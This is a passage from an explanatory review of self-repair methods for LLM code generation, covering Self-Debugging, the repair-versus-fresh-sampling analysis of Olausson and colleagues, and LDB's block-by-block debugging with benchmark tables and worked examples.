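The trained models then repair their programs without an interpreter. They write a program, predict its output on each visible test, and either submit it or rewrite it. Maimon and colleagues hide the expected output from the model while it predicts. In Self-Debugging, the model has both the expected and the actual output before it starts its dry run, so it can fit the dry run to an answer it already knows. The trained models lost relatively little accuracy when they used predicted outputs instead of real ones.

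### How many rounds, and how many samples

Chen and colleagues allow ten rounds, but most successful repairs end within three, and the first round produces nearly all the improvement. On TransCoder, one round with test results and explanation raised Codex's accuracy from 80.4% to 92.0%, and later rounds together added half a point. On Spider, later rounds together changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. Zhong and colleagues saw a similar plateau after two or three rounds when they reimplemented the method for their comparison with LDB.

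The paper's abstract also claims that repair can match or beat baselines that generate more than ten times as many programs. The evidence is on Spider, where Codex reached 80.8% by repairing a single query and 80.7% by writing 16 queries and taking the most common result. On TransCoder, repairing one program did better than taking five samples and came close to taking ten. The claim fails on MBPP, where ten samples without repair gave 72.2% and repairing a single program gave at most 70.8%. Repairing the program chosen from the ten samples raised accuracy to 75.6%.

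These comparisons count only the initial programs, not the other text that the model must write. To repair one SQL query, the model explains the question and the query, gives a verdict, writes a new query, and then explains the new query and gives a verdict on it. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2024) later accounted for this extra text.

### Which bugs it fixes

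Most successfully repaired programs were already nearly right. On TransCoder with GPT-3.5, 62% of the fixes corrected a wrong output and 38% corrected a crash. On MBPP with GPT-4, the shares were 69% and 31%. These percentages are consistent with totals of 21 and 39 repaired programs, so they are rough.

Over 30% of the fixes on TransCoder deal with differences between C++ and Python. In C++, dividing the integer 9 by 5 gives 1, while Python's `/` gives 1.8. A function that counts the trailing zeros of a factorial therefore returned 1.8 where the test expected 1, and the repair was to replace `/` with `//`. The failed test makes this bug easy to identify, which helps explain why the test result alone works so well as feedback on translation.

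On MBPP, about two thirds of the wrong seed programs had problem-specific logic errors. More than a tenth needed only a different argument order or type, details that MBPP's short descriptions often omit and only the test shows.

The fixes on Spider were also small. The most common corrected wrong filter conditions (26%), added a missing instruction to remove duplicate rows (17%) or fixed how the query combined tables (14%). The test result could not identify these mistakes, so the model had to notice that its query did not quite match the question.

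## Repair against drawing fresh samples at equal cost (2023)

Every repair takes at least one more call to the model, which could instead be used to generate a new program from scratch. The comparisons in the Reflexion and Self-Debugging papers mostly don't account for this.

Olausson and colleagues argue that repair is worthwhile only if it solves more problems than resampling at the same cost, where resampling means drawing fresh programs from the same prompt and using the tests to find a correct one. Few studies had made this comparison. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of self-correction, finds that many studies lacked a strong baseline and cites Olausson and colleagues among the exceptions.

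### When a repair is the better buy

Let $p$ be the chance that a fresh program solves a given problem, and $q$ the chance that one repair fixes a wrong program. At least one of two fresh programs solves the problem with probability $p + (1-p)\,p$. A seed program followed by one repair solves it with probability $p + (1-p)\,q$. So repair is better than drawing a second fresh program only if $q > p$.

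Repair has difficulty outperforming fresh sampling because the two methods' chances of success tend to rise together. Olausson and colleagues found that stronger models repair their programs more often on easier tasks, but a fresh sample is also more likely to be correct on those tasks.

GPT-4's repairs on HumanEval passed 49.6% of the time, while about 80% of its first programs were correct in the Reflexion comparison. Repair could still do better than a fresh sample, because most of the failed programs come from problems that are hard for GPT-4, and a fresh sample would also pass less often on those than the 80% average suggests.

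### The repair tree

The experiment grows a tree of programs for each task, with the task description at the root.

1. The model draws $n_p$ seed programs independently from the same prompt.
2. An interpreter runs them on all of the task's tests. If any program passes, the task counts as solved.
3. For each failed program, a model reads the task, the code and the error message, and writes $n_f$ feedback strings. Each is a short explanation of what is wrong.
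4. For each feedback string, the code model writes $n_r$ repaired programs.

In the paper's example, the task is to count the days until the next Sunday, starting from tomorrow. The seed program computes `(7 - index) % 7`, where Sunday has index 0, so it returns 0 on a Sunday instead of 7. The feedback is to remove the modulo operation, which fixes the program.

When one model does all the work, it writes the explanation and the new program in a single reply, so $n_{fr}$ replaces both $n_f$ and $n_r$.

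The tree is only one repair deep, so the model doesn't revise a repaired program that still fails, whereas Reflexion, Self-Debugging and LDB keep revising the latest version for several rounds. The feedback resembles a Reflexion reflection, but no memory passes from one attempt to the next, and the model never sees a runtime trace with variable values as it does in LDB. The study therefore tests repair in general, not any of the three methods as published.

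All the tests are visible to the model, which repairs its code against the same suite that decides whether the task is solved. Incorrect code that passes the suite would go unnoticed, so the scores do not measure accuracy on hidden tests. The comparison is still fair because the baseline uses the same tests to pick its winner. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) defend the use of visible tests in *Demystifying GPT Self-Repair for Code Generation*, the first version of the study, by pointing to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the code.

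The tasks are the HumanEval problems and a random 300 from the APPS test set (60 introductory, 180 interview-level and 60 competition-level), all of them self-contained Python problems. The models, all from 2023, are Meta's open 13-billion-parameter Code Llama and the March versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### One budget worked by hand

A tree with $n_p$ seed programs and $n_{fr}$ repairs of each contains

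$$k = n_p + n_p \times n_{fr}$$

programs. The baseline is pass@k at the same $k$. Ten seeds with one repair each make 10 + 10 × 1 = 20 programs, so the comparison is with 20 fresh ones. Two seeds with ten repairs each make 2 + 2 × 10 = 22.

This count treats the feedback text as free. The study's first version used a different score, pass@t, which plots the pass rate against the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) that the model generates. For a task $\psi$ and a repair tree $T$, it is

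$$\text{pass@t} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,T \text{ contains a program that solves } \psi\,] \quad \text{at} \quad t = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\text{size}(T)\,]$$

where the size includes every token of code and feedback in the tree.

Counting tokens instead of programs can make a large difference. The first version equates 7,000 tokens with about 45 GPT-4 programs, or roughly 155 tokens per program. If an explanation takes 50 tokens and every seed fails, the tree with ten seeds uses 10 × 155 + 10 × 205 = 3,600 tokens for its 20 programs, enough for 23 fresh ones. The tree with two seeds uses 2 × 155 + 20 × 205 = 4,410 tokens for its 22 programs, enough for 28 fresh ones. Under pass@t, the fresh-sampling baseline therefore gains the most programs when the tree spends its budget on repair.

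It still undercounts the computation repair uses, because it counts only what the model writes. The model also has to read a repair prompt containing the task, the failed program, the error message and a worked example.

### How the pass rates are estimated

Olausson and colleagues generated one very large tree per task and reused it, because generating new trees for every combination of settings would have taken too much computation. Each tree had 50 seed programs and 25 repairs of each wrong one. To score a setting such as ten seeds with one repair each, they drew a random subtree of that shape and checked whether it contained a passing program. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results (bootstrapping). Reusing one pool introduces some bias, but the standard deviation of the pass rates stayed below two percentage points.

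The experiments used 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 initial programs with 1, 3, 5 or 10 repairs each. The baseline stops at 50 fresh programs, so six of these 20 combinations are too large to compare with it.

### Results for the three models

In the final version of the study, the best tree shapes beat fresh samples by these margins. The gains are relative, so a 5% gain would raise a 60% pass rate to 63%.

| Benchmark | Model | Best gain over fresh samples |
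|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code Llama | 10% |
| HumanEval | GPT-3.5 | 3% |
| APPS | GPT-3.5 | marginal, and only with the most seeds |
| APPS | GPT-4 | 8% |

Each figure is the best of up to 14 shapes, so a user who had to choose a shape in advance would usually get a lower result. Some shapes did worse than the baseline. With GPT-4 on APPS, ten seeds with one repair each reached 1.05 times the baseline, while two seeds with ten repairs each reached 0.97 times.

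Repair did a little worse when measured in tokens. In the paper's first version, repair with GPT-3.5 on APPS did not beat the baseline at any budget, while repair with GPT-4 raised the pass rate from 66% to 71% at 7,000 tokens. Olausson and colleagues later repeated all the experiments with a version of pass@t that skips the repairs whenever a seed passes, and the broad trends held.

In a sequential version of the experiment, the model repaired one program until it reached the repair limit, and only then started a new one. Repair did somewhat worse in this version, especially where the baseline was already high. This order is closer to how people use a chat assistant and to how the three methods work.

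The effect of problem difficulty on repair varied by model and dataset. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both gained more from repair on harder APPS problems. GPT-3.5 gained up to 34% on competition-level problems, but this was a relative gain on a small number, since only 1.5% of its repairs there passed. Code Llama gained less as problems got harder. GPT-3.5 also started from about the same accuracy on introductory APPS problems as on HumanEval, but of these two, repair helped only on HumanEval. One conjecture in the paper is that vague task descriptions and uninformative tests also affect repair, in addition to the relative sizes of $p$ and $q$.

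### Why the starting programs matter more

Adding seed programs consistently improved results relative to the baseline when the number of repairs per program was fixed. Adding repairs while the number of seeds was fixed brought very small gains at large budgets and losses at small ones. The first version of the study explains that more seeds raise the chance that at least one is close to a correct program, and only such a program is likely to be repairable.

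A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model picks a workable approach to a problem 30% of the time but always makes a mistake in the code. Each repair fixes the mistake half the time, but no repair can fix a wrong approach. With two seeds and ten repairs each (22 programs), the repairs almost always fix a workable seed, so the chance of success is about the chance of having one, 1 − 0.7² = 51%. With ten seeds and one repair each (20 programs), every seed has a 15% chance of leading to a correct program, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.85¹⁰ = 80%.

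Models tend to stick to a failed program once they have seen it. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, measured this in code models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. When the prompt included a model's failed program, the model returned a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when it started again from the original prompt.

Whether repair beats resampling depends on the model. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, repair matched or beat five fresh samples for the three strongest of four models tested, while Verma found that resampling did better for the smallest models. Zhong and colleagues plotted a resampling curve for LDB.

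Other researchers replaced the fixed tree with a search that decides where to use the next call. *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* introduced REx, which weighs refining the program that passes the most tests against refining one that has been refined less. Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Make Every Expansion Count*, trained a small model to rank proposed edits before the repair model writes any code for them. On trees known to contain a fix, their method found one after 11.5 revisions on average, compared with 14.6 for the best competing method. With eleven repair models not used in its training, it led REx by only one point at a limit of 16 revisions, 84.8% to 83.8%. Each of these trees grows from a single seed program, so the search can't start over with a new one.

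### Better feedback from a stronger model

Olausson and colleagues suspected that explaining the failure is the weak step in self-repair. To test this, they had one model write the code and a stronger one write the feedback. The table gives the share of all sampled repairs that passed, so it is not comparable with the repair success rate, which is a share of programs.

| Code and repairs by | Feedback by | HumanEval | APPS |
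|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | Code Llama | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Code Llama | GPT-3.5 | 20.1% | 2.2% |
| Code Llama | GPT-4 | 39.3% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 22.4% | 4.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | – | 11.5% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 49.6% | 10.8% |

Code Llama's repairs on HumanEval passed more than four times as often with GPT-4's explanations as with its own. Code Llama wrote the repairs in both cases, so it could produce many of the fixes once it had a good explanation. Every pairing of a weaker model with GPT-4's explanations also beat both self-repair and fresh samples from the weaker model at every budget. In the first version of the study, GPT-3.5 reached 54% on APPS with GPT-4's feedback at 7,000 tokens, against 50% with fresh samples.

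The budgets in this experiment are equal in number of programs or tokens but not in money, because GPT-4 cost more per token than GPT-3.5. A buyer would also need a reason not to use GPT-4 to write the code as well.

### Human feedback on GPT-4's failures

For GPT-4, the strongest model, Olausson and colleagues compared human explanations of failed programs with the model's own. They used 40 failed GPT-4 programs, two from each of 20 APPS tasks. Fifteen graduate students and one machine learning engineer each explained in words what was wrong with five programs, so every program got two human explanations. GPT-4 had already written two for each. It then wrote 25 repairs from every explanation, for a total of 2,000 from the human explanations and 2,000 from its own.

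| Difficulty | Tasks | Passed with GPT-4's feedback | Passed with human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 14 | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 3 | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3 | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 20 | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Replacing GPT-4's feedback with human feedback raised the share of passing repairs from 33.3% to 52.6%. The relative advantage grew with difficulty, but the evidence for this is thin because 35 of the 44 passing repairs with human feedback at the competition level came from a single program. Easy tasks make up 70% of the sample but only a fifth of the 300 APPS problems used elsewhere in the study. Weighting the three difficulty levels as in that larger set gives shares of about 21% with GPT-4's feedback and 43% with human feedback.

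The participants saw the error message and GPT-4's two explanations before they wrote their own, so the experiment compares GPT-4 alone with people who had GPT-4's help. It also leaves out the time people spent on each program, so it can't show whether human feedback is worth that time.

The task-by-task results show that repair success depended heavily on the explanation. Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 41 led to no passing repair in 25 tries, 24 led to at least 21, and the other 15 fell in between. In one task, the program receives two neighbouring corners of a square and must print the other two, going counter-clockwise. GPT-4's code placed them on the wrong side. GPT-4 gave two explanations for the same program and error message. In one, it suggested swapping the signs in the calculations, and all 25 repairs passed. In the other, it suggested swapping the calculations for the third and fourth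 corners, which only changes their order, and all 25 failed.

For 16 of the 40 programs, neither of GPT-4's explanations produced a passing repair. With the human explanations, 10 programs still had no passing repair.

Olausson and colleagues also read all 160 explanations and judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 to be obviously inaccurate, against 7 of the humans' 80. One of GPT-4's inaccurate explanations concerns a vote-counting program. A candidate wins with more votes than any other, but the code required more than half of all votes. GPT-4 advised accepting exactly half as well, but the winner in the failing test had 4 of 11 votes, so the program would still have failed.

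People proposed large changes slightly more often than GPT-4 (23 cases against 18), and GPT-4 proposed small changes more often (54 against 42). Only two human explanations contained a block of code or pseudocode, so copied code cannot explain much of the difference. Seven of the human explanations included some doubt, and none of GPT-4's did.

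## LDB (2024): checking real variable values block by block

A dry run can mislead because the model predicts the variable values itself. LDB takes the values from an actual run and has the model check them one block at a time.

Zhong and colleagues objected that earlier repair methods treat the program as "an indivisible entity", so the model must judge the whole function at once. They also objected that these methods rely on results available only after the run, such as a wrong output or an error message, which they consider too little when the code has complex branches or data structures. LDB imitates a programmer who sets breakpoints, which pause the program at chosen lines, and inspects the variables until they find one with a wrong value.

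### Basic blocks and the control flow graph

A basic block is a sequence of code with one entry and one exit. Whenever its first instruction runs, the rest run once each, in order. A control flow graph has a node for each basic block and an arrow wherever the program can go from one block to another, so it covers every path the program could take. A single execution follows one path through the graph and may visit the same block many times.

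GPT-3.5's original seed program for `is_sorted` loops over positions in the list, which the version shown earlier simplified to pairs of neighbours. The letters mark the blocks:

```python
def is_sorted(lst):
    for i in range(len(lst) - 1):                  # A
        if lst[i] > lst[i + 1]:                    # B
            return False                           # C
    return not any(lst.count(x) > 1 for x in lst)  # D
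```

The program goes from A to B if any positions remain and to D if none do. It goes from B to C if the two numbers are out of order and otherwise back to A. On the failing test, `[1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4]`, the run passes through A and B five times, returns to A, and ends at D without reaching C.

### One round of LDB

1. **Profiling.** If the program fails a visible test, LDB runs it on that test, records the executed blocks in order, and saves the values of the variables after each one.
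2. **Debugging.** The model receives the failed test, the blocks and the values. For each block it gives a verdict, correct or incorrect, and a short explanation.
3. **Regeneration.** The model receives the task description, the verdicts and the explanations, and writes the whole function again.

Let $B_i$ be the $i$-th block in the run and $V_i$ the variable values after it. The model takes the values before the block, the code, and the values after it, $(V_{i-1}, B_i, V_i)$. It outputs a verdict $D_i$ on whether the block, given these values, did what the task requires, and an explanation $E_i$. This is a smaller question than in Self-Debugging because it covers only one block and its values.

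Zhong and colleagues set the model's temperature to zero for the verdicts, so it always picks the most likely next word. If a rewrite leaves the program unchanged, the next round therefore produces practically the same verdicts.

### The prompt for `is_sorted`

The prompt gives the failed test with the real output, `False`, and then lists the executed blocks. Each entry shows the block's code between two comment lines giving the variable values before and after it runs. The third entry, `[BLOCK-2]`, contains lines A and B. The comment above them gives `i` as 1, the comment below gives it as 2, and both repeat the unchanged list. Joining A and B makes this block slightly larger than the textbook definition allows. For each block, the model returns a small data record with the block's name, the verdict and the explanation. The middle columns of the table follow from the test input.

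| Block | What ran | `i` before and after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loop starts, compares 1 with 2 | none, 0 | correct |
| 1 | Compares 2 with 2 | 0, 1 | correct |
| 2 | Compares 2 with 3 | 1, 2 | correct |
| 3 | Compares 3 with 3 | 2, 3 | correct |
| 4 | Compares 3 with 4 | 3, 4 | correct |
| 5 | Loop ends, final `return` runs | 4, 4 | incorrect |

The model explains that blocks 1 to 4 each correctly compare an element with the next. For block 5, it proposes the condition `lst.count(x) > 2`, to allow for the original occurrence of the number. The rewritten program makes only that change and passes the visible and hidden tests.

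The reasoning behind the correct fix is muddled. The model writes that the function returns `False` if any element has more than one duplicate, and then objects that the task requires it to return `False` under that same condition. Only the model's last sentence, about the original occurrence, identifies the mistake.

The run showed which of the two `return` lines produced the output, which a model with only the test result has to guess. It did not show that `lst.count(2)` is 2, because LDB saves the variables at the end of a block and the counts exist only while Python evaluates the last line. The model still had to work out the counts, the decisive step, without help from the trace.

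Real values help more directly in another example from the same appendix. A function should find all words of at least four characters, but its search pattern `\b\w{4}\b` matches only words of exactly four. On the text "Please move back to stream", the variable `res` holds `['move', 'back']` after the second block, so "Please" and "stream" are visibly missing. Changing `{4}` to `{4,}` fixes the pattern.

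That example belongs to a prompt for models that continue a text instead of answering in a chat. The prompt shows the format through worked examples, one of which contains an error. The function should add up the odd numbers at even positions, but it tests for even numbers, so the worked answer marks blocks 1 to 4 as incorrect. Block 0 contains the same faulty line, but the answer marks it correct because it sets the starting total to zero. When a block does two things, a single verdict for the whole block can hide a mistake in one of them.

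### Long runs

A loop produces a new block for every pass, so a short program can have a very long trace. For a sorted list, `is_sorted` produces one block per element, and a thousand elements would overflow the prompt. LDB therefore shows at most ten blocks, the first five and the last five, and limits the input to 3,097 tokens.

The whole program stays in the prompt, so the model can still read the code of a skipped block, but it doesn't see the variable values there. Suppose a function should add up the absolute values of 20 numbers but adds them with their signs, and only the tenth number is negative. The first five blocks show correct running totals. The last five show totals that are too low, but each of them adds its own number correctly. The total goes wrong at the tenth number, which is in a skipped block, so the model has to find the bug from the code as if there were no trace.

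The trace can also omit a step between two long loops. If a function reads a list in one loop, sorts it, and then loops through it again, the sort may be among the skipped blocks even though it runs only once. LDB samples blocks by position, whereas a programmer would set breakpoints where they suspected a bug.

### One query for all the blocks

LDB asks for all the verdicts in one query. Let $N$ be the number of tokens needed to show one block and $B$ the number of blocks. If the model judged the blocks one at a time in a continuing conversation, query number $i$ would contain the first $i$ blocks and cost $iN$ tokens. All $B$ queries together would cost

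$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} iN = \frac{B(B+1)}{2}\,N = O(B^2 N)$$

tokens. The single query shows each block once and costs $BN$, or $O(BN)$. The six blocks of `is_sorted` take $6N$ tokens in one query and $21N$ in six. At the limit of ten blocks, the figures are $10N$ and $55N$, so batching saves a factor of at most 5.5 in each round.

The quadratic token count comes from assuming that every query repeats the earlier blocks. The definition of a state doesn't require this, because the values before a block already summarize what happened earlier. Separate queries that each contained one block and its values would also use $O(BN)$ tokens for the trace, but they would repeat the task description and the program $B$ times.

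### Lines, blocks or whole functions

Zhong and colleagues tested the choice of unit by running two variants of LDB on HumanEval. The line version saves the variables before and after every line, while the function version saves them only at the start and end of the function.

| Unit | GPT-3.5: accuracy | Rounds | Tokens | CodeLlama: accuracy | Rounds | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 73.8% | – | – | 49.4% | – | – |
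| Line | 80.5% | 6.4 | 24K | 53.7% | 9.1 | 72K |
| Block | 82.9% | 6.2 | 23K | 55.5% | 7.8 | 52K |
| Function | 79.9% | 8.1 | 27K | 53.7% | 9.3 | 54K |

Rounds and tokens are averages per problem. CodeLlama is the open model with 34 billion parameters.

Blocks performed better than single lines or whole functions on all three measures with both models. Zhong and colleagues explain that a single line is often hard to interpret without the lines around it, while checking a whole function gives no detail about what happened inside it.

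The function version of LDB gives the model the values at the start and end of a function, which are the test input and the output. The failed test already contains both, so this version adds the model's assessment but almost no new information. It still solved 10 more problems than the seed programs, compared with 15 for the block version. With CodeLlama, the gains were 7 and 10. About two thirds of LDB's gain on HumanEval therefore comes from running the tests, having the model write an assessment, and allowing ten rounds, and doesn't depend on intermediate values.

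The remaining third is five problems with GPT-3.5 and three with CodeLlama. Even in the most favourable case, where the block version solved every problem that the function version solved and five more, two equally good versions would produce a split that one-sided one time in sixteen, which falls short of the usual one-in-twenty standard. The block version did solve more problems with both models.

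The model saw about twice as much of a long run with the line version as with the block version but did slightly worse, which supports the choice of blocks. The line version shows up to 50 lines because Zhong and colleagues assumed five lines to a block, a figure they took from a 1996 paper on processor design. Blocks in the prompts they print have two or three lines, so ten blocks cover perhaps 25 lines.

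### The token cost of an extra solved problem

The number of tokens used per additional solved problem depends on which problems the token average covers. If it covered all 164, LDB with blocks and GPT-3.5 would have used 164 × 23,000 tokens, or about 3.8 million, to solve 15 more problems, which is about 250,000 tokens each.

The published average of 6.2 rounds must cover only the programs that went through repair, and the token average very probably does too. GPT-3.5 got 121 of the 164 problems right at the start, and these needed no repair. The other 43 could use at most ten rounds each, so an average over all 164 problems could not exceed 2.6 rounds.

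On that assumption, repair used at most 43 × 23,000 tokens, or just under a million. That is about 66,000 tokens for each additional problem solved. These are upper estimates because a wrong seed program that passes the visible tests never enters the repair loop.

| Unit | GPT-3.5: tokens per extra problem | CodeLlama: tokens per extra problem |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 94,000 | 850,000 |
| Block | 66,000 | 430,000 |
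| Function | 116,000 | 640,000 |

With GPT-3.5, a debugging round takes about 3,700 tokens when LDB checks the program block by block and 3,300 when it checks whole functions. Checking whole functions still takes more tokens overall because it needs more rounds. CodeLlama needs far more tokens per solved problem than GPT-3.5, mainly because it fixes only 10 of its 83 wrong programs and uses most of its rounds on the rest.

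If GPT-3.5 needs 500 tokens to read a HumanEval task and write a program, the 23,000 tokens that LDB uses on a problem would be enough for 46 fresh programs. Zhong and colleagues compared LDB with fresh sampling at equal numbers of rounds, not tokens, so their comparison doesn't account for this difference.

With GPT-3.5, LDB solved only two more problems after 20 rounds than after ten, reaching 84.1% accuracy. Each round used 3,700 tokens per unsolved problem, and up to 28 problems were unsolved, so the ten extra rounds used as much as half a million tokens for each additional problem solved.

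### Harder problems and stronger seed programs

To support the claim that LDB suits complex code, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the TransCoder problems into easy, medium and hard based on their reference solutions. LDB improved accuracy most on the hard problems, by 9.1 points. But GPT-3.5's first translations were also worst on those problems, so LDB had more errors to fix. Repair success rates for each level would help distinguish this from an advantage on complex code, but the published comparison gives only accuracy gains. The hard problems are also hard only relative to the others, since every problem is a single self-contained function.

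Seed programs from better sources contain fewer errors, and presumably subtler ones. On HumanEval, Zhong and colleagues ran LDB on programs written by GPT-4 and on programs that Reflexion had already revised.

| Seed programs | Debugger | Before | After | Wrong programs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 75.0% | 82.9% | 13 of 41 |
| Reflexion | GPT-3.5 | 91.5% | 95.1% | 6 of 14 |
| Reflexion | GPT-4o | 91.5% | 98.2% | 11 of 14 |

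A weaker model can thus repair a stronger model's code, as Codex did for GPT-3.5 in the Self-Debugging experiments. GPT-4's programs solved two more problems than GPT-3.5's before debugging, and both sets solved 82.9% afterward.

The Reflexion rows show that a second method can fix programs that the first one left incorrect. Reflexion used tests it wrote itself to decide when to stop, while LDB uses the examples in the task description, so some of the six fixes may come from the different tests rather than the block verdicts. Zhong and colleagues describe these seed programs as Reflexion's output with GPT-3.5, but the programs' score almost matches the 91.0% that Shinn and colleagues reported with GPT-4.

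With GPT-4o, LDB solves 161 of 164 HumanEval problems, close to the maximum score. GPT-4o is also a much better programmer than GPT-3.5. It solved 90.2% of HumanEval when writing programs from scratch in the MGDebugger experiments, so it could probably have solved some of the 14 remaining problems without seeing a trace. The right control would have been to have GPT-4o write new programs for those 14 problems.

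### Whether LDB finds the right block

Zhong and colleagues also measured how often LDB correctly identified the block containing the bug. For each program LDB had repaired, GPT-4 judged this from the task, the seed program, the runtime values, the verdicts and the final program. It judged LDB correct in 93.7% of cases on HumanEval, 95.3% on MBPP and 86.7% on TransCoder.

The sample contains only successful repairs, so on HumanEval it leaves out the 28 programs that LDB with GPT-3.5 failed to fix. Most of the mislocated bugs should be in those programs, because a wrong verdict usually leads to a bad rewrite. The figures therefore measure how often a successful repair started from the right block, and LDB's accuracy over all attempts must be lower. GPT-4 also saw the final program, so it could infer the bug's location from the change.

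The samples are small. The percentages are consistent with 16 programs on HumanEval, 43 on MBPP and 30 on TransCoder, with one, two and four mislocated bugs respectively. The model still fixed the program in all seven cases, so it can make a repair without a correct verdict. Zhong and colleagues suggest that TransCoder is harder because its programs are more complicated and their purpose is only implicit in the original C++ code.

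GPT-4 also labelled about 80% of the bugs as semantic errors, where the code runs but does the wrong thing, and the rest as syntax errors. A program that breaks Python's syntax rules cannot run and so has no trace, which suggests that GPT-4 used the syntax label for crashes as well.

### Real values in other repair prompts

LDB shows the model real variable values block by block, asks for a verdict on each block, and repeats this over several rounds. Three later studies put real values into repair prompts without the blocks and verdicts, so they test LDB's main premise, that real values help repair, but not the full method.

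Haque, Babkin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with three prompts. The first contained a faulty program and a failed test, and the second added a line-by-line trace of the run. In the third, modelled on Self-Debugging, the model wrote the trace itself. The bugs came from student exercises (Refactory), contest submissions (RunBugRun) and planted errors in Java (HumanEval-Java), so the models were repairing code they had not written. The table gives the share of proposed fixes that passed all tests.

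| Model | Bugs | Failed test only | With real trace | With model-written trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Refactory | 52.5% | 50.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | HumanEval-Java | 38.0% | 33.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | RunBugRun | 46.5% | 44.5% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4 | Refactory | 79.1% | 73.7% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4 | HumanEval-Java | 49.3% | 51.1% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4 | RunBugRun | 52.9% | 55.8% | 60.2% |

The real trace beat the model-written one in five of six rows, which is consistent with LDB's argument for using real values. But it often did worse than the plain failed test with no trace, which it beat in only two rows, both with GPT-4.

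Length seems to be part of the reason. On HumanEval-Java and RunBugRun, failed fixes came from longer traces than successful ones, though on Refactory the pattern reversed. Harder bugs may also produce longer traces, so the correlation doesn't prove that length causes the failures. The stronger evidence is that results became more consistent when Haque and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the trace first. The shortened trace gave the highest share of correct fixes in three of the six settings and the second highest in the others. This supports LDB's limit of ten blocks, although LDB cuts by a fixed rule and can't pick out the relevant part of a trace as a model can.

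Adnan and Kuhn added the comparison with fresh programs. They took tasks that four Qwen2.5 models had failed to solve in an ordinary repair loop and gave each task six more calls. Breakpoint Debugging wrote the real variable values as comments beside the lines that produced them, while the other method generated six fresh programs. Unlike LDB, Breakpoint Debugging uses a trace only when a program returns a wrong answer, since a crash already points to a line. It doesn't divide the code into blocks or have the model judge them, because a single function fits in the prompt.

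| Benchmark | Unsolved tasks | Solved with trace | Solved with fresh programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 299 | 227 |
| HumanEval | 40 | 21 | 20 |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 22 | 29 |

The tasks are counted once for each model that failed them. The trace had a clear advantage only on BigCodeBench, whose tasks call a wide range of library functions. The advantage grew with model size, from 93 against 84 tasks for the smallest model to 58 against 34 for the largest. On the contest problems of LiveCodeBench, the trace gave no gain even on the visible tests. Adnan and Kuhn think that contest programs more often fail because the whole approach is wrong, in which case the trace is an accurate record of a program doing the wrong thing. They did not label the causes of failure, so this remains a hypothesis.

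Models given the trace were more likely to change their code. On BigCodeBench, they returned the previous program unchanged in 8% of attempts, compared with 28% in the ordinary loop. On every benchmark, models solved more tasks in total and used fewer tokens when given only the trace from the first failed test than when given traces from all failed tests. LDB also works from one failed test at a time.

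Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do Code Semantics Help?*, compared several ways of writing a trace, including code comments, a separate list of values and a plain-language description. They fine-tuned three open models on repair examples with and without traces, and no format was consistently best. The models trained without traces did best in seven of nine comparisons on writing code. Traces also helped little in the prompts of a repair loop, but that test used LiveCodeBench, where Breakpoint Debugging also failed to help.

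LDB's benchmarks are closer to the favourable cases, because HumanEval and MBPP problems are short, the visible test shows the failing input, and many bugs are slips such as writing `> 1` instead of `> 2`. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that longer programs may need block-by-block summaries, as in LDB, but they did not test this.

### The need for correct tests

Zhong and colleagues name one limitation, which is that LDB needs correct tests. It uses them to choose which run to examine, and the expected output shows that something in that run is wrong. They left open whether a model could debug from the intermediate values alone, without an indication of whether the result is right.

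A wrong test can make any of the three methods break a correct program, and LDB's prompt increases the risk because it presents the run as a failure and requires a verdict on every block. If `is_sorted` is correct and the test is wrong, a model that marks all six blocks as correct leaves nothing to fix in the next step, but one that marks the last block as incorrect will probably change `> 2` to `> 1` and restore the original bug.

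## The three methods tested side by side (2024)

None of the papers that introduced the three methods compares all three. Zhong and colleagues compared LDB with Self-Debugging and used Reflexion only to generate seed programs. Later in 2024, Shi and colleagues ran all three as baselines for MGDebugger and got nearly the opposite order, with LDB mostly last.

### LDB ahead of Self-Debugging

Zhong and colleagues tested Self-Debugging and LDB with the same seed programs, visible tests, model settings and limit of ten rounds. They rebuilt Self-Debugging from its description because no code was available. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column shows LDB's lead over the better version of Self-Debugging as a number of problems solved.

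| Model | Benchmark | Seed program | Self-Debugging, explanation | Self-Debugging, dry run | LDB | LDB's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | HumanEval | 73.8 | 81.1 | 80.5 | 82.9 | 3 of 164 |
| GPT-3.5 | TransCoder | 82.3 | 85.9 | 86.1 | 87.7 | 9 of 560 |
| GPT-3.5 | MBPP | 67.6 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 8 of 500 |
| CodeLlama | HumanEval | 49.4 | 53.0 | 54.3 | 55.5 | 2 of 164 |
| CodeLlama | TransCoder | 69.8 | 79.4 | 76.4 | 79.6 | 1 of 560 |
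| CodeLlama | MBPP | 51.2 | 55.6 | 57.2 | 57.4 | 1 of 500 |
| StarCoder | HumanEval | 39.0 | 38.4 | 39.0 | 39.6 | 1 of 164 |
| StarCoder | TransCoder | 61.8 | 68.9 | 65.7 | 69.8 | 5 of 560 |
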